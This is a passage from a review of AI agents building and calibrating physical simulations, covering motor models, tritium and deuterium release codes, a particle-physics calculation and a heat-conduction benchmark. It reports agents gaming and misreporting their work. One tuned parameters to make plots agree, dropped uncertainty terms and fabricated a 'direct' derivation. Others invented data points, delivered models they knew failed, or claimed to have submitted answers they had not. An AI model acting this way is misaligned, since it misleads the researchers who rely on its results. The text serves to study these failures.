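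The standard remedy is to add an unknown function for the discrepancy, so that the model becomes y = βx + δ(x) plus noise. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends this when the errors left after fitting form a smooth pattern, or when the model neglects an important effect. In O'Hagan's example, a flexible δ makes the range for β much wider and stops it from shrinking around the wrong value, but the estimate still misses 0.65. This is because every β has a δ that fits perfectly. If the efficiency is assumed to be 0.5, δ can make up the difference, and no number of measurements in the same range can show whether 0.5 is right.

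That requires outside knowledge. O'Hagan improves the estimate by requiring δ to be zero and flat at x = 0 and to slope downwards at two points further along, because losses should vanish at low effort and grow as effort increases. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) objects that such strong conditions on the slope of an unknown function are not easy to obtain. They are fairly easy to guess for a machine with friction, but much harder for a climate model with dozens of interacting formulas.

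### Compensating errors in models built by agents

Agents make the same kind of mistake when they fit physical models to measurements. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave agents written descriptions and noisy measurements of devices and asked them to build simulations in Modelica, a language for assembling physical systems from standard parts. Four of the devices were simulations, so the right answer was known. A model of one of these four passed the behaviour test if its typical error against the measurements was at most √2 times the noise in every experiment the agent had received. At that limit, the model's own error is as large as the noise.

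One device was a battery driving a motor and a load. Two equations describe the motor:

L di/dt = U − Ri − kₑω

torque = kₜi

where i is the current, ω the speed, U the battery voltage, R the resistance and L the inductance. The constant kₑ sets the voltage that the turning motor generates against the battery, and kₜ sets the torque per unit of current. The motor converts electrical power kₑωi into mechanical power kₜiω. These have to be equal, so in a motor of this type kₑ and kₜ are the same constant.

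One agent fitted the two parameters separately and got 0.614 and 1.158. The resulting model motor delivers 1.89 times the power it takes in. Over twenty seconds, it turned 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy into 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy. Yet the model's error never exceeded 1.03 times the noise, and it also passed five experiments that no agent had seen.

No experiment that measures only current and speed could have exposed the error. Multiplying U, R, L and kₑ by the same factor doesn't change the current that solves the first equation. The torque depends only on kₜ and the current, so the speed stays the same too. The fitted voltage, resistance and inductance were about 1.87 times too low. A data sheet or a simple comparison of power in and power out would have revealed this.

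Of the 68 models with a motor or similar converter, only this one failed the power check. It came from the smallest language model in the study to pass any behaviour test. The case shows that such an error can pass behaviour tests, but one in 68 suggests that it is rare. Two stronger set-ups, Opus 5 with Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex, solved all four simulated tasks in every run.

A more common error came from how agents handled the input. They received the force on a moving mass as a series of samples, and many joined the samples with straight lines. This turns a sudden step into a ramp, which delays it. The fitting procedure partly made up for the delay by changing the mass. Eight runs with three language models put the mass between 1.04 and 1.06 percent too low. On another device, eight runs with models from four companies missed the mass by 2.47 to 2.64 percent. When given the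 input as it was actually applied, the same structures fit at the correct values. The runs agreed because they shared a mistake, although scientists often take agreement between independent attempts as a sign that the answer is right.

These models still fitted poorly enough to reveal the mistake. Of the 58 failed runs by language models that reached the required accuracy at least once, 39 missed the threshold on the data the agent had used for fitting. In 23 of those 39, the agent reported an excess error or a limitation of the model but delivered the model anyway. The instructions had given the noise level but no threshold. When Frochte and Schmidt stated the threshold on three of the worst combinations of agent and task, 13 of 24 runs succeeded, compared with none of nine under the original instructions. Stating the threshold led the agents to compare their errors with it, but only those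 that also changed how they reconstructed the input succeeded.

Agents that tune climate-related models also seem to produce compensating errors. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) cites *UrbanSurface-Agent*, an anonymous 2026 submission in which an agent tuned a model of urban land surfaces. The agent's changes improved the results but failed a check of process consistency. Weston and colleagues describe this failure as a sign of compensating errors. Such a model could, for instance, get a street's temperature right by storing too much heat in the walls and losing too much to the air.

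### Checks that expose a wrong mechanism

Varying the inputs exposes a patch if the value it needs changes with the input, the effect exceeds the tolerance, and the inputs vary widely enough. On the battery-driven device, some models had friction that grows with speed, as in the true system, and others had constant friction. Both kinds passed, because after the start the speed never differed from its average by more than 15 percent in any experiment. Doubling the largest load did not distinguish them either, but a load heavy enough to nearly stop the drive did.

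Changing the device can reveal more than changing its input. Frochte and Schmidt increased a sled's mass or spring stiffness by half, both in the true system and in the models. Only 6 of the 19 models that had passed stayed within the limit, although most of the others missed it narrowly in a single experiment. Such tests are easy to run in simulation but would be expensive on a real sled.

A limiting-case probe shows what a number does only if someone knows what result to expect. Setting a counterterm to zero can also worsen a fit to real galaxies, but that doesn't make the counterterm a patch. The CLAX-PT result was suspicious because the real-space spectra turned out to depend on α, which the agent had introduced to repair two redshift-space quadrupoles. Nguyen proposes running such probes automatically before every commit. For the impossible motor, setting kₑ to zero would not be informative,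 because any motor model would then go wrong. The useful probe is to force kₑ and kₜ to be equal and fit again, which would give an equally good fit and show that the second constant was never needed.

The easiest check is to ask what each tuned number means. Nguyen calls this a physics audit and suggests requiring it whenever an agent introduces a parameter. The agent answered the question about α correctly as soon as Nguyen asked it. But the motor model could pass such an audit, because kₑ and kₜ are both real properties of a motor, and the fault is that the model separates them when they are the same property. The agent even listed both constants in its report and wrote that the data had forced it to separate them. The straight-line model of the simple machine would also pass, because its one parameter has a clear meaning even though its value is wrong.

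Checking conservation laws reveals the motor immediately and needs no reference code, but it misses errors that conserve energy, such as friction on the wrong part. Frochte and Schmidt's fifth device was a real switching magnet, and two of the models that agents built of it behaved indistinguishably. One had pole dimensions close to the magnet's, so an engineer could adapt it to a new design by changing those dimensions. The other produced the same curves with lengths and areas that matched no part of the device. The engineer who had built the magnet found the difference by reading the files.

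## Building a model when there is none to copy

When an agent copies a program, the reference code supplies the structure of the calculation and a correct value for every intermediate step. If there is no reference code or published model, the agent has to decide which physical processes matter and which approximations to make, and it can usually compare only the final output with measurements. If the two disagree, the agent has little to help it find the fault. Agreement is also weaker evidence that the model is right, because different models can produce much the same curve.

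Suppose a ceramic grain releases its gas slowly when heated. The gas may be diffusing slowly through the grain, or it may be caught in traps and take a long time to escape. Either model can roughly fit one release curve if its rate is adjusted. But doubling the grain's radius makes diffusion take four times as long and does not change how long an atom stays in a trap. An experiment with larger grains could therefore decide between the models, while more measurements on the same grain might not.

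### A published model of tritium release

In May 2026, Bhave and colleagues reported using agents for both kinds of task in TMAP8, Idaho National Laboratory's tritium code. The team picked two experiments by outside groups, one with a published model and one without, and had agents simulate them. Each time, the developer first asked the agent what the experimenters had observed, which mechanisms could explain it, how TMAP8 could represent those mechanisms, and what the agent planned to do.

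The experiment with a published model concerned lithium titanate, a ceramic that could produce tritium inside a reactor. Kobayashi and colleagues had irradiated it with neutrons, heated it by 5 kelvin per minute and recorded the tritium that came out. Irradiation creates defects that trap tritium, and heating gradually heals them, a process called annihilation. In TMAP8's version of the model, the concentration of trapped tritium, C_T, changes as follows:

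∂C_T/∂t = α_t C_empty C/N − α_r C_T − k C_T

Here C is the concentration of mobile tritium, C_empty is the concentration of empty traps, and N is the concentration of sites in the crystal. The first term describes tritium entering traps, the second its escape, and the third its release when the defect holding it heals.

Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, left out the third term, reproducing an omission in the published description, which was ambiguous at this point. Without the term, tritium can remain in traps that no longer exist, so the program overestimated the trapped amount and responded wrongly to healing. Human review and testing found the mistake, which automatic checks alone had missed. The measured curve was probably a weak check, because few defects heal below about 750 kelvin and most of the tritium has left by that temperature. A limiting-case test would have been stronger, because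 no tritium should stay trapped if healing is made extremely fast.

The task was also less specified than it looked. Kobayashi and colleagues did not clearly state how the number of traps relates to the number of defects, so the Idaho team had to assume the two were equal at the start.

With the published coefficients, the simulated release had a root-mean-square percentage error of 23.1 percent against the measurements. The agent then helped set up a calibration that adjusted eight coefficients and reduced the error to 9.2 percent. The lower figure is the error on the same curve used for calibration, so it does not show how well the model would predict another sample.

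The better fit also does not establish the individual coefficients. At 650 kelvin, mobile tritium diffuses about 19 times faster with the calibrated values than with the published ones, but the traps also hold it more strongly. A rough calculation from the equations, assuming most traps are empty, suggests that a grain loses 63 percent of its trapped tritium in 36 minutes with the published values and 29 minutes with the calibrated ones. These times are close because changes in the other coefficients largely offset the faster diffusion.

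### A new model of deuterium release

The experiment without a published model used tungsten containing deuterium, a heavier, non-radioactive form of hydrogen. In a laboratory, tungsten grows a thin oxide film that it would mostly lack in a reactor, so researchers need to know how the film affects their measurements. Kremer and colleagues had heated samples with films of different thicknesses. The thicker the film, the more deuterium came out as heavy water and the less as deuterium gas.

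For this task the Idaho team used Codex, running ChatGPT 5.4. The agent found and reused an earlier TMAP8 model of damaged tungsten with six kinds of trap. It then proposed two ways to represent the oxide and recommended treating the film and the metal as separate regions joined at an interface, which needs extra equations for what crosses the boundary. After the agent built this version, the developer judged it more complicated than necessary and switched to a continuous model. The continuous model uses one set of equations for the whole sample, with an oxygen concentration that is high in the film and zero in the metal.

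In the continuous model, deuterium leaves the surface in two ways. Pairs of atoms form gas at a rate proportional to C², where C is now the concentration of mobile deuterium. Pairs that combine with an oxygen atom form heavy water at a rate proportional to C² times the oxygen concentration. The coefficient for heavy water is very small at low temperatures but exceeds the one for gas above about 520 kelvin. A thick film can therefore keep producing heavy water late in the experiment, while a thin one runs out of oxygen and its remaining deuterium leaves as gas.

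The model reproduced the main trends in four samples with films from 1 to 15 nanometres thick. The only physical difference between the four simulations was the film thickness, so the match is better evidence than four separate fits would have been. It is still only qualitative. For the 15-nanometre film, for example, the model shows some of a late peak in deuterium gas that had disappeared in the experiment.

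The data also leave room for other explanations. Kremer and colleagues thought that the oxide delayed the release partly by acting as a barrier. The TMAP8 model reproduces the main trends without such a barrier, since deuterium moves through its oxide as easily as through tungsten. Kremer and colleagues also suggested that deuterium travels along the surface to the last patches of oxygen. The model cannot represent this because its only dimension is depth. Bhave and colleagues therefore describe their fitted values for oxygen movement and surface release as "calibrated effective kinetics", not as a description of the mechanism.

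The team asked the agent to read the measurements off a published graph. The agent captured some complicated trends but left out some points and invented others, without expressing any doubt, and someone eventually had to do the job by hand. These errors could have undermined all of this work. When there is no reference code, the measurements are the main test of the model, so an agent that invents data points makes the test of its own work unreliable.

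The work took about 70 commits, some by people alone and others by the developer and the agent together. According to Bhave and colleagues, the agent introduced the explicit oxygen layer, a feature new to TMAP8, on its own initiative. It could simplify its work when the developer asked, but did not reliably do so unprompted. The developer contributed mainly by recognising when a model had become more complicated than the experiment justified.

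### What the Idaho comparison can show

Comparing the two cases does not show how much harder an agent's work becomes when no model exists, because the experiments, the agents and the language models all differed. The code repository also lists different developers, Lin Yang for the tritium case and Pierre-Clément Simon for the deuterium case.

The estimate of time saved has similar weaknesses. An experienced contributor had once taken four to five days on a comparable case. With an agent, a developer who knew little about the physical model finished a task of the same class in about six hours, which is five to seven times faster if a working day is eight hours. Bhave and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled comparison and offer it as an indication for well-defined implementation tasks, so it should not be applied to inventing a model.

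For the deuterium case, they emphasise a different benefit. Building a second version of a model by hand takes a lot of work, so a scientist may keep the first one that works tolerably. With an agent, it takes little work to build both and compare them. The agent also produces more code, input files and documentation for people to check.

### A particle-physics calculation

*Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026) reports a calculation in quantum field theory that Claude Opus 4.5 carried out under supervision. No one had published the result before, but much about it was already known.

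When an electron and a positron collide and annihilate, they can produce sprays of particles called jets. The C-parameter describes the shape of the whole event. For particles of negligible mass, it is

C = (3/Q²) Σ EᵢEⱼ sin²θᵢⱼ

where Q is the total energy, and the sum runs over every pair of particles, with energies Eᵢ and Eⱼ and an angle θᵢⱼ between them. Two back-to-back jets give C = 0. Three particles give at most 3/4, which they reach when they share the energy equally and fly apart at 120 degrees. Each of the three pairs then contributes 1/9 × 3/4, and three times the sum is 3/4.

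A value of C above 3/4 requires a fourth particle, and physicists' usual approximation fails just above this limit. The approximation expands the answer in powers of the strength of the strong nuclear force, but its terms contain logarithms of c = (8/3)(C − 3/4), which grow without bound as c approaches zero. At c = 0.001, ln²c is about 48. Resummation adds up the largest of these terms to all orders and gives a finite curve.

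In his account of the project, Schwartz says the problem suited a second-year graduate student because the method was established and an expert could check every step. He and two colleagues had already solved it for two related measures of an event's shape, thrust and heavy jet mass. Schwartz first asked leading models to produce the whole paper from one prompt, and they all failed. He then guided Claude using only text prompts, never editing a file himself. Claude worked through a plan of 102 tasks and produced more than 110 drafts in two weeks.

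The first complete draft took three days and looked professional, but the agent had made plots agree by changing parameters instead of finding the errors. The agent in CLAX-PT did much the same with the number 0.27. For a later plot, Schwartz asked for an uncertainty band based on three kinds of variation. The agent dropped one kind because it made the band too wide, then smoothed the curve.

### The wrong jet functions

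The most serious error was in the factorization formula, which splits the calculation into a hard function for the production of three jets, a jet function for how each jet spreads, and a soft function for low-energy radiation. The agent had summarised the earlier work on thrust and heavy jet mass at the start, and its notes (Anthropic's *Task 1.1*) list the same parts. Schwartz writes that the agent had copied something from a different physical system without modifying it.

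Comparing the draft of 22 December, Schwartz's *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation* (2025), with the published version suggests that the draft copied its jet functions from the earlier work and only rescaled them. In the draft, a jet of mass m raises C by (8/3)m²/Q², whichever way it splits. In the published version, the increase is (9/2) sin²φ m²/Q², where φ is the angle between the plane of the splitting and the plane of the three jets.

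The draft's formula fails when all the particles lie in one plane. In that case C cannot exceed 3/4, however many particles there are, but the formula predicted that a jet splitting within the plane would push C above that limit. Replacing 8/3 with another constant would not help, because the increase has to be zero for some splittings and positive for others. This was the same general kind of architectural misfit as the missing directional damping in CLAX-PT. Elsewhere, the draft correctly stated that soft radiation within the plane has no effect.

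The draft still passed important tests. It gave the coefficients of ln²c and ln c that Catani and Webber had found in the 1990s, and it agreed with a standard simulation once the agent had fitted two further coefficients. The corrected calculation gives the same coefficients of ln²c and ln c. The dependence on φ adds terms containing ln 3 to the jet functions, because the average of ln(12 sin²φ) over all angles is ln 3, but terms in the soft function cancel them. Agreement with the known coefficients therefore could not show whether the jet functions were right, although the resummed curve depends on the jet and soft functions separately.

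In another supposed check, the agent seems to have worked backwards from the answer. The draft reports a direct calculation of a term in the soft function, with the result 12C_F + 2β₀, exactly what its consistency condition required. But the integral it started from equals (2C_F + C_A) times a number that comes only from angles. C_F and C_A measure how strongly quarks and gluons radiate, whereas β₀ also depends on how many types of quark exist, so the integral could not have produced it. The published result, 2(2C_F + C_A) ln 3, has the right form.

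### Diagnosis and repair

By this stage, general requests to look for mistakes no longer turned up anything. Schwartz did not spot the wrong formula immediately either, and needed hours to confirm the problem. The short prompt that followed began "Your collinear sector is wrong" and told the agent to derive a new jet function from first principles. The agent then corrected the formula and recalculated what depended on it. As with the hint about damping in CLAX-PT, the agent could do the physics once someone had told it where to look. The evidence is somewhat firmer here than for CLAX-PT, because the faulty draft survives.

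Schwartz also had to tell Claude which standard cross-checks to run, such as confirming that the answer does not depend on an arbitrary energy scale. Each check exposed more bugs. Schwartz estimated that a student who did not know how to do one of these checks might need two weeks, but Claude took about five minutes.

GPT solved the hardest integral, and Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed working. Agreement among all three was usually a good sign, but in a few places they had all missed terms. None could correctly handle a leftover log(4π) from a routine step that removes infinities.

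Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a student. These are one expert's guesses, and nobody has tested them by doing the project either way. They also assume an expert supervisor. A supervisor without that expertise might have accepted the draft of 22 December.

Schwartz concludes that models lack "taste", the sense of which ideas will prove fruitful. The project is only indirect evidence for this, because Schwartz had chosen the problem and the method before the agent began. It is better evidence about diagnosing errors, since the agent could generate a derivation, a plot or a replacement formula in minutes but did not recognise that a plausible formula belonged to another problem. In the Idaho deuterium case, too, the agent quickly built alternatives and a person chose between them. Newer models have since overtaken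 those used in both projects, so the projects show where the agents needed help at the time, not a fixed limit.

### Independent review under nuclear rules

TMAP8 complies with NQA-1, a quality standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote for the nuclear industry, although fusion codes don't have to. The standard contains around 150 requirements for software, which apply more strictly where safety depends on the program.

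Under NQA-1, someone other than the originator must verify the work. The Idaho laboratory's plan specifies an independent human reviewer, and Bhave and colleagues conclude that no agent can fill this role, even one assigned to find faults in another agent's work. Agents may check a contribution beforehand, but a person has to decide whether to accept it. The team also treats whoever directs an agent as the author of everything it produces, so a developer cannot count as the independent reviewer merely because the agent typed the code.

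The omitted annihilation term is the main evidence for this rule. An agent that implements a model from a paper tends to copy the paper's errors, and Bhave and colleagues argue that humans are needed because they "can reason beyond the source document". This argument supports independent review more strongly than it supports human review in particular. A person who only compared the code with the paper would also have missed the term, while an agent asked what happens to tritium when its trap disappears might have found it. To catch this kind of error, the reviewer has to check the physics as well as the transcription. Other reasons to require a person are accountability and the risk that similar models share blind spots, as the three models did in Schwartz's calculation.

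Such a review takes time, and agents can produce code faster than people can read it. The Idaho rules therefore treat code as a defect if it adds bulk without improving function, clarity or testing, and the developer must revise or remove it. Reviewers also need to know why the developer and the agent made particular choices. The agents' readable summaries of their sessions sometimes abbreviated or obscured these decisions. The team therefore keeps the full logs of recent work and suggests instructing agents to record critical decisions explicitly.

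## Recognising that a supplied simulator is wrong

Nguyen and Schwartz each found an agent relying on a calculation with the wrong structure, but two cases cannot show how often agents make this mistake. In November 2026, Weston and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built a controlled test for it. In their benchmark, SciResearch-Eval, an agent works with a simulator that may be wrong, and the graders know exactly what is wrong with it. They ran nine language models on 93 tasks, three times each, for a total of 2,511 episodes.

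### Measuring a plate with a flawed simulator

Each task concerns a plate of unknown material. A heater warms the front face, and the back loses heat to the air. The agent has to find the conductivity k, the heat capacity per unit volume ρc, and a coefficient h for how fast the back loses heat.

The AI starts with temperature readings from one experiment and may run four more, choosing the heater's power, the duration and where the thermometers go. It also gets a simulator that solves the heat equation for a one-piece plate, and a tool that fits the simulator to the readings. It must report each property with a range that it is 95 percent sure contains the true value, and predict the outcome of an experiment it cannot run, with three times the permitted power and duration.

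The "real" plate is itself a simulation, on a grid four times finer than the agent's and sometimes with extra physics. The graders therefore know the true properties exactly, which they could not with a laboratory sample. The agent does not know which of these situations it is in:

| What is wrong | What a careful scientist would do |
|---|---|
| The data cannot determine all three properties | Report wide ranges, or design an experiment that separates the properties |
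| The simulator's grid or time steps are too coarse | Refine them before blaming the physics |
| The simulator lacks a physical effect, and may also be too coarse | Fix the numerics, then find a way round the missing effect or allow for it |
| Several simulators are on offer, and one or none is right | Pick the right one, or recognise that none fits |
| Nothing (about 30 percent of tasks) | Accept the simulator |

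In 38 of the tasks, the agent has no correct alternative to the supplied simulator, which lacks one of four effects: a conductivity that changes with temperature, a glued joint inside the plate that resists heat, radiation from the front face, or heat loss through the sides. These are architectural misfits, because the simulator cannot reproduce the plate's behaviour with any values of k, ρc and h. Even so, in one example with a glued joint, the best fit looked nearly perfect on a graph, but its conductivity was 12 percent too low. The remaining errors formed a pattern and reached about 25 times the thermometer noise.

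### Scoring a stated range

The benchmark scores each range on a logarithmic scale, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for a poor conductor as for a good one. The score, where lower is better, is the width of the range, plus 40 times the gap between the range and the true value if that value lies outside it.

Suppose the true conductivity is 0.70 and an agent reports a range from 0.80 to 1.75. The width is log₁₀(1.75/0.80), or 0.34. The range misses by log₁₀(0.80/0.70), or 0.058, and 40 times that is 2.32. The score is the sum, 2.66. A wide range from 0.35 to 1.40 contains the truth and scores 0.60, while a precise one from 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025.

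The multiplier of 40 gives an agent reason to report its 95 percent range honestly. Lowering the bottom of the range by a small amount d adds d to the penalty for width, but subtracts 40d from the penalty for missing if the truth lies below the range. This reduces the expected penalty as long as the chance of the truth lying there is above 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent. The same holds at the top, so the best range leaves out 2.5 percent on each side and covers the remaining 95 percent.

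### Results at default settings

Most of the models coped with the procedural problems. When the grid or time steps were too coarse, the ranges from GPT-6 Astra and all the newer Claude models always contained the truth. Some others did badly, and the ranges from the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from Gemma 4 contained it only 37 percent of the time. This coverage rate was at least 83 percent for every model when the data could not determine all the properties, and at least 85 percent when one of several simulators was right.

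The models differed much more on tasks with missing physics. The table covers the 38 tasks with a missing effect and no correct alternative. The last three models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

| Model | Coverage | Named the missing effect | Ran a low-power experiment | Based its answer on one experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% | 50% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% | 70% | 96% |
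| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 25% | 42% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 14% | 7% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 3% | 17% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 14% | 31% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 0% | 28% | 1% |

The two leaders did not succeed by giving wide ranges. Astra's typical error was about 0.2 percent, and its ranges typically extended about 3 percent either side of its estimate. Opus's typical error was about 17 percent, but its ranges extended only about 8 percent either side. The other six models had typical errors between 17 and 20 percent, although they differ greatly in general ability. They were fitting the same flawed simulator, often to similar data, so similar errors are not surprising.

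A habit of distrusting every simulator does not explain the leaders' results either. On the tasks where nothing was wrong, Astra and Fable gave narrow ranges that contained the truth at least 99 percent of the time.

Opus always gave good ranges when one of the supplied simulators was right, but its coverage fell to 30 percent when none was. The exact figure is uncertain because only three tasks test the second case, but the difference is large, so choosing the best available simulator is evidently easier than rejecting all of them.

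Checking predictions would have missed nearly all of this. In every episode with missing physics, the result of the forbidden experiment fell within the ranges stated by Astra and the current Claude models, even when their conductivity estimates were badly wrong. Ignoring model discrepancy has this effect, as in O'Hagan's simple machine example.

### Noticing, naming and correcting

Handling a wrong simulator involves three abilities. An agent notices a misfit if it sees that the simulator differs from the data by more than noise can explain. It names the cause if it identifies the missing effect, such as a glued joint. It corrects for the problem if it reaches the right value, with a range that reflects the real uncertainty. Agents often manage one of these without another, although they sound like steps a scientist would take in order.

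The benchmark does not separately score whether an agent notices the misfit. The fitting tool reports the misfit at each thermometer, so every agent had access to this evidence. Opus still typically based its answer on a fit that missed the data by 21 times the noise. Its low rate of naming the cause could mean that it overlooked the misfit, or that it saw the misfit but did not work out the cause.

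Noticing is not enough in any case: the agents that Frochte and Schmidt studied often admitted a model's shortcomings but delivered it anyway.

Naming the missing effect helps a model, but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Opus's ranges contained the truth 77 percent of the time when it named the effect and about 54 percent when it didn't, the second figure being inferred from its overall coverage of 62 percent. For Astra the figures were 100 and 82 percent, so Astra did better without a diagnosis than Opus did with one. The clearest case of success without a diagnosis is heat loss through the sides, which Astra named in only one of 33 episodes, though its ranges contained the truth 85 percent of the time.

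The naming rates depend on two language models, Opus 5.5 and Astra, which judged the agents' conclusions without being told which agent wrote each one. Weston and colleagues counted a diagnosis only when both judges accepted it, and the judges agreed on 98 percent of 1,684 conclusions. Nobody compared the verdicts with those of human readers. An earlier keyword search had given Opus a naming rate of 59 percent instead of 35, because it also counted conclusions that mentioned the effect without identifying it as the cause of the misfit.

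### Finding conditions where the simulator works

Astra could correct for an effect it had not named because it looked for experiments that the simulator could describe accurately. Suppose the conductivity is 0.70 at room temperature and rises by 0.01 per degree of warming, but the simulator assumes it is constant. If an experiment warms the plate by 50 degrees on average, the fitted value will be about 1.20. At 25 degrees it will be about 0.95, and at 2 degrees about 0.72, which is close to the true room-temperature value. However, noise matters more when the plate warms less. Thermometer noise of 0.05 degrees is 0.1 percent of a 50-degree rise but 2.5 percent of a 2-degree rise.

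Weston and colleagues describe a task like this, in which the true conductivity at room temperature was 0.70. Opus heated the plate strongly in every experiment and reported 1.2, with a range from 0.80 to 1.75. That range received the score of 2.66 given above. Astra added gentle experiments and reported 0.70, with a range from 0.68 to 0.72.

Opus already had enough information to get this right. It had fitted the simulator to two experiments separately, which gave it evidence that the fitted value depended on the heating. A straight line through the two results reaches 0.71 at zero warming, but Opus reported a compromise between the fits.

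Running a gentle experiment is not enough if the agent then bases its final answer on data that the simulator cannot fit. Sonnet 5.5 did this in 37 of the 48 episodes in which it ran a gentle experiment. Astra nearly always relied on a single experiment, typically one that the simulator fitted to within 1.4 times the noise.

Gentle heating does not help with a glued joint. In a steady state, heat flowing at a rate q per unit area through a plate of thickness L produces a temperature drop of

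qL/k + qR

where R is the resistance of the joint. A simulator without a joint attributes the whole drop to the material, so it infers a conductivity of k/(1 + kR/L). If the joint adds 14 percent to the plate's resistance, the result is about 12 percent too low. The heating rate q does not appear in this formula, so the error is the same however gently the agent heats the plate.

The solution is to put thermometers inside the plate. Between two points on the same side of the joint, the temperature falls at a rate of q/k, regardless of the joint. Astra did this in one episode and found an unexpectedly large temperature drop between a quarter and half of the way through the plate. It wrote that it had estimated the conductivity "from gradients outside this region".

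Short experiments reduce the effects of radiation and side losses, because the front face has less time to warm up and radiate, and cooling at the sides has less time to affect the middle of the plate. Gentler heating does little to reduce the radiation loss relative to the signal. Near room temperature, a surface radiates heat almost in proportion to how much warmer it is than its surroundings, so the loss and the signal shrink together.

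### Advice in the prompt

Perhaps the weaker models could do all this if advised to. To test this, Weston and colleagues added a paragraph of advice to the prompt for the three Claude 5.5 models and repeated 66 of the tasks, including all 38 with missing physics.

One version explained that the fitting tool calculates its ranges as if the simulator were correct. It told the agent to estimate the possible bias, for instance by comparing different experiments, and to widen its ranges. This made no detectable difference to any model's scores or coverage. A second version listed good scientific practices, such as looking for patterns in the errors and checking that the grid was fine enough. It raised Opus's coverage by 5 points but did not detectably help the other two models.

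The third version described Astra's method: look for conditions in which the simulator is accurate, confirm that it fits those data, and base the answer on them. The models followed this advice, and their scores improved by factors of 2.5 for Opus, 1.6 for Sonnet and 1.8 for Haiku. But coverage rose by only 4 points for Opus, 7 for Haiku and not at all for Sonnet. Although the estimates moved closer to the truth, the models also narrowed their ranges, so the truth often remained outside them.

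Coverage for each missing effect shows where the advice worked:

| Missing effect | Fable 5.2 | Astra | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductivity changes with temperature | 100% | 100% | 73% | 98% |
| Glued joint | 100% | 99% | 77% | 80% |
| Radiation | 99% | 93% | 70% | 63% |
| Heat loss through the sides | 97% | 85% | 35% | 32% |

The advice nearly solved the problem of changing conductivity, which only requires turning down the heater. It helped little with the joint or the side losses, even though it suggested shorter experiments and different thermometer positions as well as weaker heating. With radiation, Opus's typical error fell from about 11 percent to 4 percent, but its coverage also fell because the ranges shrank faster than the errors.

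The researchers had written this advice after seeing how Astra solved the test tasks, so they published a plan and then repeated the experiment on newly generated tasks. Scores improved by factors of 2.2, 1.7 and 1.7, and coverage again hardly changed.

Nguyen's general request to reconsider also failed, but naming a physical concept led the agent to redesign the calculation. The heating tasks suggest a limit to such help. Advice worked well when it specified one definite action, but agents often failed when they still had to work out which experiment would isolate the problem.

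### More time to reason

Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers let users choose how much reasoning to allow. Opus 5.5 could do much more than its results at the default setting showed. The table gives its results on the tasks with missing physics. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

| Opus 5.5 setting | Tokens written per episode | Coverage | Named the missing effect | Based its answer on one experiment |
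|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3,500 | 62% | 35% | 39% |
| High | 5,100 | 76% | 65% | 72% |
| Extra high | 47,200 | 97% | 92% | 95% |
| Maximum | 75,700 | 93% | 93% | 99% |

At the maximum setting, Opus scored 23 times better than at its default, and its score was not detectably different from Astra's default score. Given the uncertainty, Astra could still be up to about 1.3 times better, and it used only 3,300 tokens.

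The dip in coverage at the maximum setting is mostly an artefact of the test. In 33 of 198 episodes, Opus used up its allowance of text to read and never submitted an answer, so these episodes counted as misses. In 16 of them, it stated that it had submitted one. With twice the allowance, 22 of the 33 episodes produced an answer and coverage rose to 99 percent.

With longer thinking, Opus became better at choosing which of its existing data to trust and at judging how uncertain the answer was. It still rarely used Astra's method of running a low-power experiment, doing so in only 18 percent of episodes even at the maximum setting, compared with 70 percent for Astra at its default. The data Opus chose still disagreed with the simulator by about five times the noise, so its ranges had to allow for some bias. The humility prompt included an instruction to make this kind of allowance but had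 no effect at the default setting, which suggests that working out the size of the bias takes a lot of reasoning.

Coverage also rose for the smaller Claude 5.5 models, from 56 to 89 percent for Sonnet and from 49 to 90 percent for Haiku. Haiku cost about nine cents an episode even at its maximum setting, while Astra cost about a dollar at its default.

Older and open-weight models did not benefit from longer reasoning. Qwen3.8 already wrote about 70,000 tokens per episode, nearly as many as Opus at its maximum, but its coverage was 38 percent. Gemma wrote ten times as much as before without any detectable improvement. The evidence is weaker for Sonnet 4.5 and Muse Glimmer, because their highest settings increased their output by factors of only 1.5 and 1.3. Long reasoning seems to help only a model that already has the relevant ability. Fable's coverage did depend on reasoning, dropping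 from 99 to 80 percent when the researchers used the lowest setting.

### The same separation in biology

Studies of agents that analyse biological data also find gaps between noticing a fault, naming it and correcting it. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated networks of 20 genes. Each network had a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agents could raise, lower or block genes and watch the effect on three traits. They then had to name the fault before attempting a repair, so they could not infer the cause from a successful repair.

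Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both restored healthy traits in all 20 networks of medium difficulty, but Opus identified the fault in only 55 percent of them and Sonnet in 35 percent. An agent can often repair such a network by changing another gene to compensate for the faulty one. This repair is more like a calibration patch than Astra's gentle heating, because it restores the output but leaves the fault in place.

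The agents rarely lacked evidence. In 91 percent of the sessions where experiments could distinguish the true fault from another that initially looked the same, the agent ran at least one such experiment. It still named the right fault in only 30 percent of those sessions.

Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models complete records of experiments and asked which of two faults was responsible. When the record included what each fault would have produced, the models were right 88 to 100 percent of the time. When they had to work this out themselves, accuracy fell to between 51 and 74 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The models could compare predictions with data but struggled to derive the predictions. The heating tasks also require an agent to derive predictions. For example, to distinguish a glued joint from a changing conductivity, it has to realise that lower power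 will change the fitted conductivity in only one of these cases.

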